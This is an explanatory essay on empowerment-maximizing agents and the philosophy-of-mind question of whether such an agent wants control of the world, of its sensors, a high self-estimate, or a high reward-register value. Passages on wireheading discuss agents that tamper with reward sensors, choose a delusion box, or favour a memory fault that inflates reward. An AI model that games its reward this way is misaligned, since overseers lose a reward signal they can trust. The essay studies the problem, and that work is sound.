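# What an empowerment-maximizing agent wants: control of the world, its own estimate, or its reward signal

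## Empowerment, and the agent that computes it

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence what the agent later senses. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005. They defined it with the mathematics of communication channels and measured it in bits. In artificial intelligence, it is one of the "intrinsic motivations", which are quantities, such as novelty or learning progress, that a designer gives an agent to pursue when no outside task supplies a reward. Agents that maximize empowerment have balanced poles, found the central places in mazes and, more recently, gathered materials and built shelters in a survival game.

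Such agents also raise a question in the philosophy of mind about what, if anything, they want. Each agent estimates its control over what it senses and acts to make that estimate high. It might want control of the world, control of its sensor readings, a high estimate, or a high value in the memory that holds its reward. During normal operation these rise and fall together, so the agent's behaviour does not readily show which one it wants.

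Suppose a program moves a marker around a grid, where a walled corridor one cell wide opens at its eastern end into a large room. On each turn the program can move the marker one cell north, east, south or west, or leave it where it is. Its only sensor gives the marker's coordinates. Before each move, the program computes how much empowerment it would have in each cell the marker could occupy next, then chooses the cell with the most. When the marker is near the mouth of the corridor, the program moves it into the room and from then on keeps it on the open floor. *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018) describes this as the greedy strategy. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) applied it to an agent in an arena of several rooms, with ties between cells broken at random.

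An account of what the agent wants has to begin with the quantity that its program computes. A natural first answer is that the agent wants to be in the room, but nothing in the program represents rooms.

### Bits from actions to sensors

The definition of empowerment uses two ideas from information theory, mutual information and channel capacity. Both build on entropy, the average uncertainty about the value of a variable:

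$$H(S) = -\sum_{s} p(s)\log_2 p(s)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and eight equally likely outcomes have 3 bits. Mutual information is the amount by which knowledge of one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. With A for the agent's action and S for its later sensor reading,

$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A)$$

where H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains about the reading once one knows the action. Take an agent with two buttons and a lamp that can shine red or green. If each button reliably produces its own colour, and the agent presses them equally often, the mutual information is 1 bit. If the lamp changes colour at random whatever the agent presses, the readings vary just as much, but all the uncertainty survives knowledge of the action, and the mutual information is 0. A lamp that obeys nine times in ten gives about 0.53 bits. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation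 as constrained entropy maximization*, reads the formula as a demand for variety and controllability together: many different outcomes, each of which the agent can bring about on purpose.

Mutual information depends on how often the agent takes each action. If it always presses the same button, its actions carry no information, however obedient the lamp. Channel capacity removes this dependence. It holds fixed the way in which actions lead to readings, p(s | a), and takes the largest mutual information that any distribution over actions could achieve. Empowerment is the capacity of the channel that runs from the agent's actions, through the world, to its own sensors. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, the standard introduction to the subject, write it for a given state r of the world as

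$$\mathfrak{E}(r) = \max_{p(a)} I(S; A \mid r)$$

Usually A is a sequence of n actions that the agent fixes in advance, and S is the sensor reading after the last action, which gives n-step empowerment. The channel from A to S must be causal. A rooster's crowing is correlated with the light it senses a few minutes later, but making it crow at midnight would not bring light, so crowing adds nothing to its empowerment over the dawn.

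When the world contains no chance, the formula becomes very simple. Each action sequence leads to exactly one reading, so H(S | A) is zero and the mutual information equals H(S). That entropy is greatest when all the readings within reach are equally probable, and then

$$\mathfrak{E} = \log_2 |S_A|$$

where |S_A| is the number of distinguishable sensor states that the agent can reach with the actions it has. (In a noisy world one needs an iterative procedure, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, to find the best distribution over actions.)

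On the grid, the agent's empowerment is the logarithm of the number of cells it can reach. With a horizon of two moves, the values are as follows.

| Where the agent stands | Cells it can reach in two moves | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Closed end of the corridor | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| Middle of the corridor | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| Last corridor cell before the room | 7 | 2.81 bits |
| First cell inside the room | 11 | 3.46 bits |
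| Open floor | 13 | 3.70 bits |

The greedy agent climbs this slope, which begins only two cells short of the room. Further back, every neighbouring cell scores 2.32 bits, so the agent moves at random until it reaches the slope. The corridor also shows the effect of the maximization. There are 25 two-move sequences, but many end in the same cell, because a move against a wall leaves the agent where it was. An agent that picked sequences at random would mostly end up at or next to its starting point, and its moves would carry about 1.88 bits to its sensor. To reach the full 2.32 bits, it must favour the sequences that end two cells away, so that all five cells become equally likely.

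A longer horizon increases the contrast. With five moves, an agent can reach 11 cells from the middle of a long corridor (3.46 bits) and 61 cells from wide open floor (5.93 bits). In the ten-by-ten maze that Klyubin and colleagues used for the first demonstration, five-step empowerment ranges from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, or from 11 reachable cells to about 46. But the horizon can also be too long. Salge and colleagues point out that with a hundred moves, the agent could reach every square of such a maze from every other. All squares would then score the same and the agent would have no reason to prefer any, a problem they call the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods".

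Empowerment counts distinguishable *sensor* states, so it depends heavily on what the agent's sensor registers. Salge and colleagues describe a grid with a box that the agent can push. If the sensor registers the box, empowerment is higher near it, since two routes to the same cell may leave the box in different places. If the sensor does not register the box, empowerment is the same everywhere, although the agent can rearrange the world exactly as much as before. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) states the general rule that an agent's influence counts only to the extent that the agent can observe it. A sensor can also inflate empowerment. If the agent on the grid has a sensor that records its own past moves, all 25 two-move sequences become distinguishable, and its empowerment is 4.64 bits everywhere, even at the closed end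 of the corridor.

Designers make use of this. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated four-legged "ant" in an arena with a ball. When the ant maximized empowerment over all 42 variables describing itself and the ball, it walked to the middle of the arena, away from the walls. When it maximized empowerment over only the ball's position, it walked to the ball and stood by it.

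### What the agent could do

An agent can be highly empowered without doing much. The agent on the open floor has 3.70 bits of empowerment whether it visits all thirteen cells or never moves, because empowerment is a maximum over every way the agent might act and doesn't depend on how it does act. Salge and colleagues stress that the distribution over actions that achieves the capacity, which is used only in the calculation, differs from the one that governs the agent's behaviour.

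Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, give the example of a football player who has many options for where to send the ball, but only one when facing an open goal and wanting to score. They call the measure that ignores such preferences "potential empowerment" and the measure of what remains after preferences narrow the choice "actual empowerment". Some machine-learning work rewards an agent with the mutual information its own policy produces, without taking the maximum. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls that quantity "on-policy empowerment", and uses "empowerment maximisation" for training a policy both to approach the capacity and to visit states where the capacity is high. The agent on the grid does only the second.

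### Actual and approximated empowerment

Salge and colleagues use the word "actual" for a different contrast, the one relevant to what the agent wants. An agent's actual empowerment depends on its body and its world. But when the agent uses empowerment to make decisions, it has to estimate it from its own model of the world, and a poor model can skew the result. The agent therefore acts on its *approximation* of its own empowerment.

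Suppose someone walls off the column of cells immediately east of the agent in the grid, and the agent's model has not been updated. The model still yields thirteen reachable cells, or 3.70 bits of empowerment, but the agent can now reach only nine, or 3.17 bits. An agent can also underestimate its empowerment. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, note that an agent may treat a region as noisy, and so as disempowering, merely because it has not explored the region enough to predict it.

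Ignorance lowers the empowerment an agent computes even when the agent makes no mistake. The 2014 paper describes an agent with four moves on an endless grid. If it knows its coordinates, its empowerment is 2 bits. If it has no idea where it is, it cannot predict any reading from any move, and the value it computes is 0. Wilson and colleagues give a similar example in a T-shaped maze, with cheese in one arm, an electric shock in the other, and a cue at the bottom that reveals which is where. Once the agent enters either arm, it keeps getting the same observation whatever it does, so its empowerment there is 0. At the start, left and right each have an even chance of leading to cheese or shock. The agent can tell their effects apart from those of visiting the cue but not from each other, so the calculation gives 1 bit. After it visits the cue, all three actions have distinct, predictable results,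 and its empowerment rises to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, although the cheese has not moved. Wilson and colleagues call the capacity under the true probabilities "objective" empowerment and the capacity under the agent's beliefs "subjective" empowerment.

Estimates of empowerment can differ from its true value, and the agent has only the estimate to go by. How much they differ in practice is an empirical question with its own literature.

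### Why build an agent like this

Salge and colleagues treat empowerment, which is measured in bits, as a proxy for preparedness. Their example is a corkscrew. Most people would say it is better to own one than not, even with no bottle to open, and they decide this without simulating the rest of their lives with and without it. Salge and colleagues explain this by saying that people value being prepared. Preparedness is in turn a proxy for future fitness, the prospect of surviving and reproducing, which no animal can compute directly. Pain is a more familiar proxy for fitness. An animal that recoils from a fire does not first estimate how burns would affect its lifespan. An agent with zero empowerment can make no difference that it could perceive. Salge and colleagues equate this condition with death, so an agent that maximizes empowerment has a built-in aversion to dying.

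Salge and colleagues discuss three hypotheses about empowerment. The behavioural hypothesis is that evolution has produced organisms which, in the absence of specific goals, behave as if they were maximizing empowerment. The evolutionary hypothesis is that adaptation tends to change organisms' bodies in ways that raise their empowerment, for instance by removing sensors that register nothing the animal can affect. The third hypothesis, about artificial intelligence, is that empowerment provides a task-independent motive whose effects help with many different goals. They acknowledge that the evidence does not yet establish any of the three, and that an agent with this motive will not seek the state its designer wants if that state is not a highly empowered one.

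Under the behavioural hypothesis, organisms only behave as if they were maximizing empowerment. Salge and colleagues decline to make the stronger claim that organisms actually compute it. For an artificial agent, we can check by reading the code, and the agent on the grid does compute empowerment.

### The loop, and two ways to close it

Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018), in *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, set out the loop between an agent and its surroundings with useful care. An action changes the state of the environment. The new state produces a sensor reading, the reading enters the agent's memory along with a record of the action, and the next action depends on memory alone. They write *p* for the probabilities that hold in the physical world and *q* for the probabilities in the agent's internal model, because the agent has no access to the former except through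 what its sensors have delivered. With the steps that compute empowerment filled in, the loop for the agent on the grid runs:

action → world → sensors → model → estimate → reward register → policy → action

The estimate is the number that the model gives for the agent's empowerment. The reward register is the memory location that stores the number the agent's decision or learning procedure reads as reward. The policy is whatever chooses actions based on all this. Engineers connect the register and the policy in two main ways, and the difference will matter to several theories of what the agent wants.

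The *planner* is the agent described so far. It has a model of how its moves change its readings. It uses the model to compute the empowerment of places it has not yet visited, stores the results in the register, compares them, and moves. It uses the model again for each decision, so once the model includes a new wall, the next move can reflect it.

The *learner* uses reinforcement learning, a family of methods that adjust a policy to make actions that led to more reward more likely. The reward ordinarily comes from outside the agent, as points in a game do. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, moved its source inside the agent, to a "critic" that supplies estimated empowerment. Calculating exact capacity from camera images takes far too much computation, so they trained a neural network to infer, from a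 starting state and a final state, which actions the agent had taken in between. The better the inference, the more information about the actions the final state must contain, so the network's performance gives a lower bound on the true mutual information. The agent then learns to move towards states where its estimate of empowerment is high.

Ji and colleagues applied the same idea in much larger settings. They replaced fixed action sequences with "skills", policies that react to events, and trained a classifier to identify from the outcome which skill the agent was executing. A state got a high estimate if many skills led from it to recognizably different outcomes. This estimate, in theory again a lower bound on empowerment, was the reward for a second policy. In Crafter, a survival game like Minecraft, they measured empowerment over the agent's inventory alone. The trained agent collected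 wood and saplings, built a crafting table, made tools, and fought or dodged zombies. In a typical run it reached 7 or 8 of the game's 22 achievements, with no reward from the game for any of them.

The planner and the learner may take the same path through the same grid, but they use the number in the register differently. If the register were frozen at zero, the planner would immediately lose all preference among cells, because they would all tie. A learner that had finished training would behave as before, because past values of the register shaped its policy and it no longer uses the current one.

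### What it is for a desire to have content

The content of a mental state is what the state is about. A belief's content fixes what would make the belief true, and a desire's content fixes its *satisfaction condition*, the state of affairs that would satisfy it. Getting coffee satisfies a desire for coffee, even if the coffee is disappointing, but vividly dreaming of coffee does not. Since a maximizer has no level at which it stops, its satisfaction condition may be better understood as a ranking that always puts more of something ahead of less, and the question of content is what that something is.

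Wilson and colleagues adopt the traditional view from the philosophy of action that beliefs are meant to fit the world and desires are meant to make the world fit them. Someone with a false belief ought to revise it, but a desire can go unsatisfied without anyone being mistaken. A person can also be wrong about whether a desire is satisfied, like someone who wants a faithful friend and unknowingly has a treacherous one.

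When the agent is beside the wall that its model has missed, the model gives thirteen reachable cells, but there are only nine. If the model amounts to a belief, the belief is false. Whether a desire is also unsatisfied depends on what the desire is for. If the agent wants to be able to reach many cells, it has less of what it wants than it estimates, and it would benefit from discovering the wall. If it wants a high estimate, it already has one, and discovering the wall would lower it.

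Philosophers, especially functional-role theorists, disagree about whether a program this simple has desires at all. Asking what it wants assumes that it has at least something like a desire. There are three broad kinds of theory about what gives such a state its content. According to teleosemantic theories, content depends on what the state, or the mechanism that makes or uses it, was selected to do. In functional-role theories, it depends on how the state currently interacts with inputs, other states and action within the system. In dispositional theories, a desire's content depends on what the agent would do, or on what would satisfy and reinforce the desire, across actual and possible situations.

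## Four things the agent might want

If a maximizer wants anything, it prefers situations that offer more of some quantity. For the example agent, that quantity could be any of four, which lie at different points on the loop from one action to the next.

*World control* is the influence of the agent's actions on chosen states of affairs outside the agent and its input devices. Let V be a variable that describes those states of affairs, such as which of several doors is open. World control over V, when the world is in state r, is the capacity of the channel from actions to V:

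$$C_V(r) = \max_{p(a)} I(A;V \mid r)$$

*Sensor control* is the influence of the agent's actions on its later sensor readings. It is the same capacity with the reading S in place of V, so sensor control is the same quantity as empowerment. World control and sensor control both depend on how the physical world would respond to the agent's actions, and the agent can be mistaken about either.

A *high estimate* is a high value of the number that the agent's model or estimator gives for its empowerment.

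A *high register value* is a large number in the memory location that the planner or the learning rule reads as reward. The program normally copies the estimate there, but a large number counts as a high register value even if it got there some other way.

Measuring the agent's world control or sensor control requires finding out what each possible action would do. The estimate and the register value are two numbers that a person could read with a debugger.

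### Control that the agent has and control that it perceives

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) quotes the original description of empowerment as the amount of control or influence that an agent "has and perceives". Control that the agent cannot perceive, such as the ability to push a box that its sensor does not register, adds nothing to its empowerment.

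Salge and colleagues compare empowerment with two properties that control engineers treat separately. Controllability is whether inputs can steer a system into a given state, and observability is whether outputs reveal which state the system is in. Empowerment combines the two in a single number, which is zero if either is completely absent.

Researchers do not always specify which kind of control they mean. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) gives the 2005 definition as the capacity of the channel from actions to the next *state*, and credits later work with replacing the state with observations. Abel and colleagues give the same 2005 definition with an *observation* in place of the state. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) measures a person's empowerment over future states, assuming that the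 person observes the state while acting. Salge and colleagues trace both versions to early work, which assumed that the agent could see the whole state of the world. The two definitions give the same number under that assumption, but differ when the agent's sensors show only part of the state.

### Four rooms

Suppose the agent can enter one of four rooms, each with the same panel of eight buttons. The agent will press one button and then take one reading through a camera. Its choice of button can carry at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits. For world control, let V be whatever the room's machinery makes or moves, excluding the buttons themselves and anything that exists only to provide the camera's input.

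Each of the eight buttons in the workshop makes a machine produce a different part, which gives 3 bits of world control. The light is poor, so the camera can distinguish only the four pale parts from the four dark ones, which gives 1 bit of sensor control. The agent's model predicts this correctly, and the program copies the estimate of 1 bit to the register.

In the booth, the buttons work a screen that fills the camera's view. Each pair of buttons brings up one of four images, which gives 2 bits of sensor control. Nothing else changes, so world control is 0 bits. The model has to predict only camera readings, so it is accurate here too. The estimate and the register value are both 2 bits.

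In the room that the model gets wrong, the buttons do nothing. The model still predicts eight different readings from them, perhaps because the agent learned the model in a room where they worked. World control and sensor control are 0, while the estimate and the register value are 3.

The buttons also do nothing in the room where the register is overwritten. The model predicts this correctly, so the estimate is 0, but a hardware fault writes 99 to the register while the agent is inside. A correct calculation over eight actions cannot return more than 3, so the 99 does not measure anything.

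| Room | World control (bits) | Sensor control (bits) | Estimate (bits) | Register value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Booth with a screen | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Room the model gets wrong | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Room where the register is overwritten | 0 | 0 | 0 | 99 |

An agent that knew this table would choose a different room under each candidate. It would go to the workshop if it wanted world control, the booth if it wanted sensor control, the room where its model is wrong if it wanted a high estimate, and the room with the fault if it wanted a high register value.

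An agent that knew the table could still get a wrong estimate in the room with the dead buttons, because the knowledge and the estimate can sit in different parts of the agent. A person who knows that the bathroom scales read two kilos light still sees the low number when they step on. Similarly, the agent could know both that the buttons do nothing and that its estimator will return 3 in that room. If it wanted a high estimate, knowing that the buttons do nothing would not make the room less attractive to it.

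Neither the planner nor the learner has such a table. The planner would rely on its own estimates and enter the room that its model gets wrong. This would not prove that it wanted a high estimate, because an agent that wanted control of the world would make the same choice if it believed the estimate. A learner that had spent time in all four rooms would come to favour the room with the fault, where it had received by far the most reward.

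Research on reward tampering draws a similar distinction. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes an agent that plays chess before a judge, who observes the board and issues a reward of 1 if the agent wins and −1 if it loses. The reward reaches the agent through a "self-delusion function", which represents whatever has happened to the reward sensor. If the agent has altered the sensor to always report 1, the function returns 1 even when the judge issues −1. The fault in the fourth room works like a function that always returns 99. Unlike the chess agent, which receives its reward from outside, an empowerment maximizer computes its own, so the tampering affects its memory rather than an input device.

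### Which parts of the world count

Whether the table's 0 for world control is correct depends on what V includes. The 0 may look like an error because the agent changes what the screen in the booth displays, and the screen is a physical object outside the agent.

Let X be the complete state of the world after the agent has acted, screen and camera lens included. The action can affect the reading only by way of X. It follows that

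$$I(A;S \mid r) \le I(A;X \mid r)$$

This is the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory. Actions cannot send more information to the sensors than to the whole state of the world. The proof is short. The chain rule for mutual information gives two ways to split up what actions reveal about X and S together (with r held fixed throughout):

$$I(A;X) + I(A;S \mid X) = I(A;S) + I(A;X \mid S)$$

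Once X is fixed, the action makes no further difference to the reading, so I(A;S | X) is zero. The term I(A;X | S) cannot be negative, so I(A;S) cannot exceed I(A;X). This holds for every distribution over actions, so it also holds for the maximum. In a deterministic world, the bound holds because each state produces one reading, so the agent cannot reach more readings than states. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* likewise observes that an agent needs some control over its environment to control its future sensor states.

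*Prediction and Empowerment* (Csaky, 2026), a working draft, states that the inequality depends on there being no "bypass channel", meaning a path from the actions to the reading that doesn't pass through the variable. The complete state X rules out a bypass, but the variable V in the table allows one because it omits the screen. The booth can therefore provide 2 bits of sensor control with no world control.

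If V is the complete state of the world, the agent has 3 bits of world control in every room, because pressing one dead button instead of another still flexes a different spring and disturbs the air differently. Wanting world control would then give the agent no reason to prefer any room. The agent in the maze had the same problem when its horizon was a hundred moves. If V is instead the image on the screen, world control is 2 bits in the booth and 0 elsewhere, and an agent that wanted it would choose the booth, just as it would if it wanted sensor control. If V covers the parts on the workbench but not the springs and the air, the agent has reason to choose the workshop, whether or not V also covers the screen. World control is therefore a distinct alternative to sensor control only once someone specifies which outside variables count.

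The number of bits does not help to decide which ones should count. Csaky gives an agent a choice between inspecting a hidden 4-bit quantity, on which its task depends, and setting an irrelevant 8-bit quantity to any value. An agent that maximizes empowerment over everything it observes sets the irrelevant quantity, since 8 bits is more than it can get any other way. It then has to guess the hidden quantity, and is right one time in sixteen.

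Sensor control also depends on a list of variables, such as the ball's position for the simulated ant, but the program contains that list. The planner's code doesn't list outside variables separately from the readings, so anyone who claims that the planner wants world control has to get a list of them from elsewhere, such as the designer's purposes or the agent's behaviour in other conditions.

Csaky shows that, once V is chosen, world control can exceed sensor control by at most the greatest uncertainty about V that could remain after the reading. It can fall short by at most the greatest uncertainty about the reading that could remain for someone who knew V. The workshop reaches the first limit, since a pale reading leaves four parts possible, which is 2 bits of uncertainty, and world control exceeds sensor control by 3 − 1 = 2 bits. The booth reaches the second. V never changes there,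 so knowing it leaves all four images possible, and sensor control is ahead by 2 bits.

The agent can also change the gap by improving its view. Suppose turning on a lamp in the workshop lets the camera distinguish all eight parts. This raises sensor control from 1 bit to 3, while world control over the parts stays at 3 bits. An agent that wanted sensor control would have good reason to look for the switch, while one that wanted world control would gain nothing from the light itself, though it might use it to check its work. Csaky uses the term "interface empowerment" for control over outside conditions, such as lighting, that affect the quality of a reading.

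### Ordinary rooms

When the lamp is on and the model accounts for it, world control, sensor control, the estimate and the register value are all 3 in the workshop. If the machine wears out until it can make only four kinds of part, and the model is updated to match, all four quantities fall to 2. If the machine seizes up, they fall to 0. The four quantities also agree in the grid with the corridor, provided that V is the marker's position. They are all 1.58 at the closed end of the corridor and 3.70 on the open floor, so an agent that wanted any one of them would head for the open floor.

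The quantities can lead to the same choices even when they are not equal. Csaky proves that when an agent picks the best option by one measure, its loss on another measure is at most the spread of the difference between the two, meaning the largest difference across the options minus the smallest. If the camera lost exactly 1 bit in every room, the spread would be zero, and an agent that chose by sensor control would still get the most world control available. In the four rooms of the table, sensor control minus world control is −2, 2, 0 and 0, a spread of 4 bits. An agent that chose by sensor control would go to the booth and give up 3 bits of world control, which is within the limit.

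The same result covers the estimate and the register value. If the model's errors and any memory faults are the same size everywhere the agent might go, they don't change which place ranks best. An observer can therefore tell from an agent's choices which of the four it wants only if the differences between them vary from place to place. The four rooms are artificial because they are designed to make those differences vary greatly.

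### The booth and the experience machine

The booth resembles a thought experiment that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1974. In it, a person can connect her brain to a machine that gives her any experiences she likes, which she will believe are real while connected. Nozick expected most people to refuse, and took this as evidence against hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only thing good in itself. If only experiences mattered to people, they would have no reason to refuse.

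The comparison shows that wanting to control the world is different from wanting to control one's experience, even for a creature that learns about the world only through its senses. Someone who refuses the machine wants to write a novel or have friends, and she knows that the machine would supply only the experience of doing so. She refuses even though she doesn't expect to notice anything missing once inside. Similarly, an agent could in principle turn down the booth even though it offers more distinguishable readings than any other room.

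It does not show that the example agent is like the person who refuses. Her refusal depends on knowing what the machine does and on being able to think of friends and novels as separate from her experience of them. The planner's calculation contains no such distinction. If a second workshop made four kinds of part, all visible, and the same pairs of buttons led to the same readings as in the booth, the planner would compute 2 bits for each and choose between them at random. A person's refusal also does not show that she wants world control in the sense defined here. She might care about having particular friends without caring how many different states of the world she could bring about.

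Nozick's machine also differs from the booth in that it plays experiences the person chose in advance. An empowerment maximizer would get nothing from these experiences, however pleasant, because its readings would be the same whatever it did, so its sensor control would be 0. An agent that wants sensor control is drawn to the booth only because the images respond to the buttons, as they do in a video game.

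Ring and Orseau's "delusion box", which *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) discusses, is a version of the experience machine for artificial agents. The box alters an agent's observations, and the agent can choose whether to use it. Ring and Orseau argue that an ordinary reinforcement learner will use it, since the box can supply the maximum reward of 1 at every step and the agent expects an average of less than 1 without it. *Model-based Utility Functions* notes that their arguments fall short of complete proofs. An empowerment maximizer would avoid a box that delivered the same perfect observation forever. To attract it, the box would have to let the agent choose among many observations.

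### The case for the sensors

Abel and Ho (2026) make a remark in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that favours sensor control. They write that when an agent never sees the state of the world and receives only a stream of observations, what it wants must be evident in how it steers that stream.

The agent's actions can depend only on what it has observed and done so far, so it will behave the same way in any two worlds that would return the same observations to every possible course of action. Any want that affects its behaviour must therefore lead it to favour some streams of observations over others, and a want for sensor control explains that preference without referring to anything beyond the observations. Abel and colleagues build this into their formalism by defining an environment as just a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation, given the history of actions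 and observations. Under that definition, the booth and the second workshop are the same environment, so the agent cannot want one more than the other.

But this definition was chosen to assume as little as possible about agents and environments, so it doesn't show that the booth and the workshop are actually the same. And although an agent's wants can show only in how it steers its observations, they need not be *about* those observations. People also act only on what reaches them through their senses, yet a man who wants a faithful friend doesn't get what he wants if his friend is secretly disloyal, even if he never finds out.

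The formula provides a better argument that the agent wants control of its sensor readings. The planner's model represents the outside world in the state r from which each action starts, but the calculation counts only differences in the sensor readings, and counts them in full even when nothing differs except the image on a screen. This would still be true if the planner had a perfect description of all four rooms, because it would still be computing the same quantity.

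## The argument that nothing settles which of them it wants

The planner's formula gives some reason to think that the planner wants to control its sensor readings, but not a conclusive one. A sailor who steers by compass may look only at the needle, yet she wants to reach port. The planner's readings may be like the needle, and the outside world like the port. Or perhaps no fact makes it more accurate to say that the planner wants to control its readings than that it wants to control the world. Philosophers, mostly using frogs as their example, have argued about the same doubt since the 1980s.

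### Flies, dots and food

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor named the *disjunction problem* in 1984. He raised it against theories on which a mental state is about whatever causes it. Suppose a state in someone's brain occurs when she sees a dog, and occasionally when she sees a distant fox. Intuitively, the state means "dog", and she is mistaken when a fox causes it. But the simple causal theory implies that the state means "dog or distant fox", since both cause it. This is a problem because she would then have made no mistake about the fox, and an adequate theory has to allow for error.

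The standard example is a frog that snaps at flies, but also at anything else small, dark and moving, including a pellet. Fodor points out in *Against Darwinism* that where the small dark things are mostly flies, a frog that aims at small dark things eats as many flies as a frog that aims at flies, so natural selection would favour both equally. The frog's visual state might represent a fly, a small dark moving thing, or food. The frog is mistaken about the pellet if the state represents a fly or food, but if it represents a small dark moving thing, the frog has seen the pellet correctly and is only unlucky that it isn't food.

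In *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*, Martínez uses a simple model to show why adding up the benefits does not help. An imaginary creature called Democritus has a mechanism that switches on near anything orange and round and makes him eat it. Most such things are peaches. Suppose he meets 9 peaches, 1 orange ball and 90 other objects, and that each peach adds 1 unit to his fitness while chewing the ball subtracts half a unit.

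| | As a detector of peaches | As a detector of orange round things |
|---|---|---|
| Correct detections | 9, worth 9 units | 10, worth 8.5 units |
| False alarms | 1, worth −0.5 units | 0 |
| Total | 8.5 units | 8.5 units |

The totals have to agree because the two descriptions label the same ten meals differently. They would agree no matter how many balls there were. But equal totals don't mean that peaches and orange round things are equivalent in every way, since all the benefit came from the peaches.

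Many philosophers have used this sort of difference to answer Fodor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of the heart, which pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. The two always occur together, but only the pumping kept our ancestors alive, so selection favoured hearts for pumping. The frog is a harder case because its ancestors got fed by responding to small dark things, so both the responding and the getting fed helped them. *Darwin and Disjunction* argues instead that a representational state looks like a solution to an animal's problem only under certain descriptions, and that the study of foraging depends on those descriptions. This may rule out some odd candidates, but "find food" and "snap at small dark things" both sound like things a hungry frog needs to do.

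### Links of one chain

The *distality problem* is the problem of determining which link in a causal chain a state is about. When someone sees a dog, the dog reflects light, the light forms a pattern on her retina, and the pattern leads to a state in her brain. That state could be about the dog or about the pattern. Considering only good viewing conditions rules out the foxes as what the state is about, but not the retinal patterns, because dogs produce those in good conditions too.

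The philosopher Fred Dretske gave the example of bacteria that oxygen kills. Tiny magnets inside them line up with the earth's magnetic field and guide them down into oxygen-free sediment. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. The magnets are wrong if they represent the direction of oxygen-free water, but accurate if they represent the direction of the local magnetic field. Giving the bacteria a second guide, such as a light sensor, would not settle what they represent, because their inner state could still represent "magnetic north or dim light".

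In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober distinguish the disjunction problem from the distality problem by how the rival contents are related. In the disjunction problem, "there is a dog" logically entails "there is a dog or a distant fox", and both are true at the same moment. In the distality problem, a dog causes a retinal pattern, usually slightly later, but doesn't logically entail it.

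A theory can solve one of these problems without solving the other. Suppose a theory says that a state is about X if and only if X makes the state certain to occur. If dogs always produce the state and distant foxes only sometimes do, then "dog or distant fox" does not make it certain, and the theory correctly says the state is about dogs. But if dogs affect the state only through the retinal pattern, a dog can make the state certain only if the pattern does too, so the theory also says the state is about the pattern. Roche and Sober examined eight theories that rely only on probabilities of this kind, along with 240 combinations of them, and found none that could solve both problems. Correlations between the agent's internal states and its surroundings are therefore unlikely to determine what it wants. Teleosemantic, functional-role and dispositional theories all use more than correlations.

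### Which problem affects which candidates

When the lamp is on in the workshop, sensor control depends on world control, the estimate depends on sensor control, and the register value depends on the estimate. This sequence runs from the machine and the camera through the readings and the model to the register. World control and sensor control are capacities, so strictly, the causes are the facts about the machine and the camera that give the agent these capacities. Every pair of the four candidates therefore raises the distality problem, including pairs that are not adjacent in the sequence.

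The disjunction problem comes in because each later candidate can have more than one source.

| Candidate | Its usual source | Another possible source |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor control | Control over the parts on the workbench | Control over a screen in front of the camera |
| High estimate | Sensor control, correctly predicted | An error in the model |
| High register value | A high estimate | A memory fault |

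Someone could therefore propose that the agent wants "control over the parts or the screen", or that it wants "sensor control or an error that looks like it". If the first proposal is right, the booth gives the agent what it wants.

The frog's difficulty, in which several descriptions fit one thing, also arises for the agent. On the open floor of the grid, the agent has thirteen cells within reach and two clear cells on every side, and it might want either of these. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, calls this kind of problem "vertical" and the problem about links in a chain "horizontal".

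Solving either problem would leave the other unsolved. A theory that ruled out screens, modelling errors and memory faults as abnormal would still leave open the choice between the parts, the readings, the estimate and the register. A rule that always selected the link furthest from the register would still leave open whether that link was the parts alone or the parts and the screen.

### What changes when the state is a desire

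Roche and Sober limit their discussion to perceptual beliefs, for which it makes sense to start with causes. But the cause of a desire is a poor guide to its content. An empty stomach makes a frog hungry, but the frog doesn't want an empty stomach. To find out what an agent desires, we have to ask what would satisfy the desire, which usually means looking at what the desire leads to.

The distality problem then applies to a desire's effects. A frog's hunger leads it to catch a fly, which gives it nutrients, keeps it alive and lets it breed. Each step helped to preserve hunger in frogs, so any of them could be what the frog wants. The encyclopedia's survey of teleological theories describes a similar chain for an antelope gene that changes the shape of haemoglobin, which improves oxygen uptake, which lets the antelopes graze on higher ground, and so on up to reproduction. The candidates for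 a desire's content can therefore be too remote as well as too close. Schulte (2019), in *Naturalizing the content of desire*, writes that most naturalists assume a desire's content is some effect the desire has the function of producing, and argues that this approach has serious problems of its own.

Looking at the effects of the example agent's moves leaves the same four candidates for what it wants, since a move changes the agent's situation, and with it the readings, the estimate and the register. But the planner's register already holds a high number for a neighbouring cell before the planner moves. If the planner wanted only a high number in the register, it would have no reason to move. So anyone who thinks it wants a high estimate or a high register value has to mean a high number for the cell it is in.

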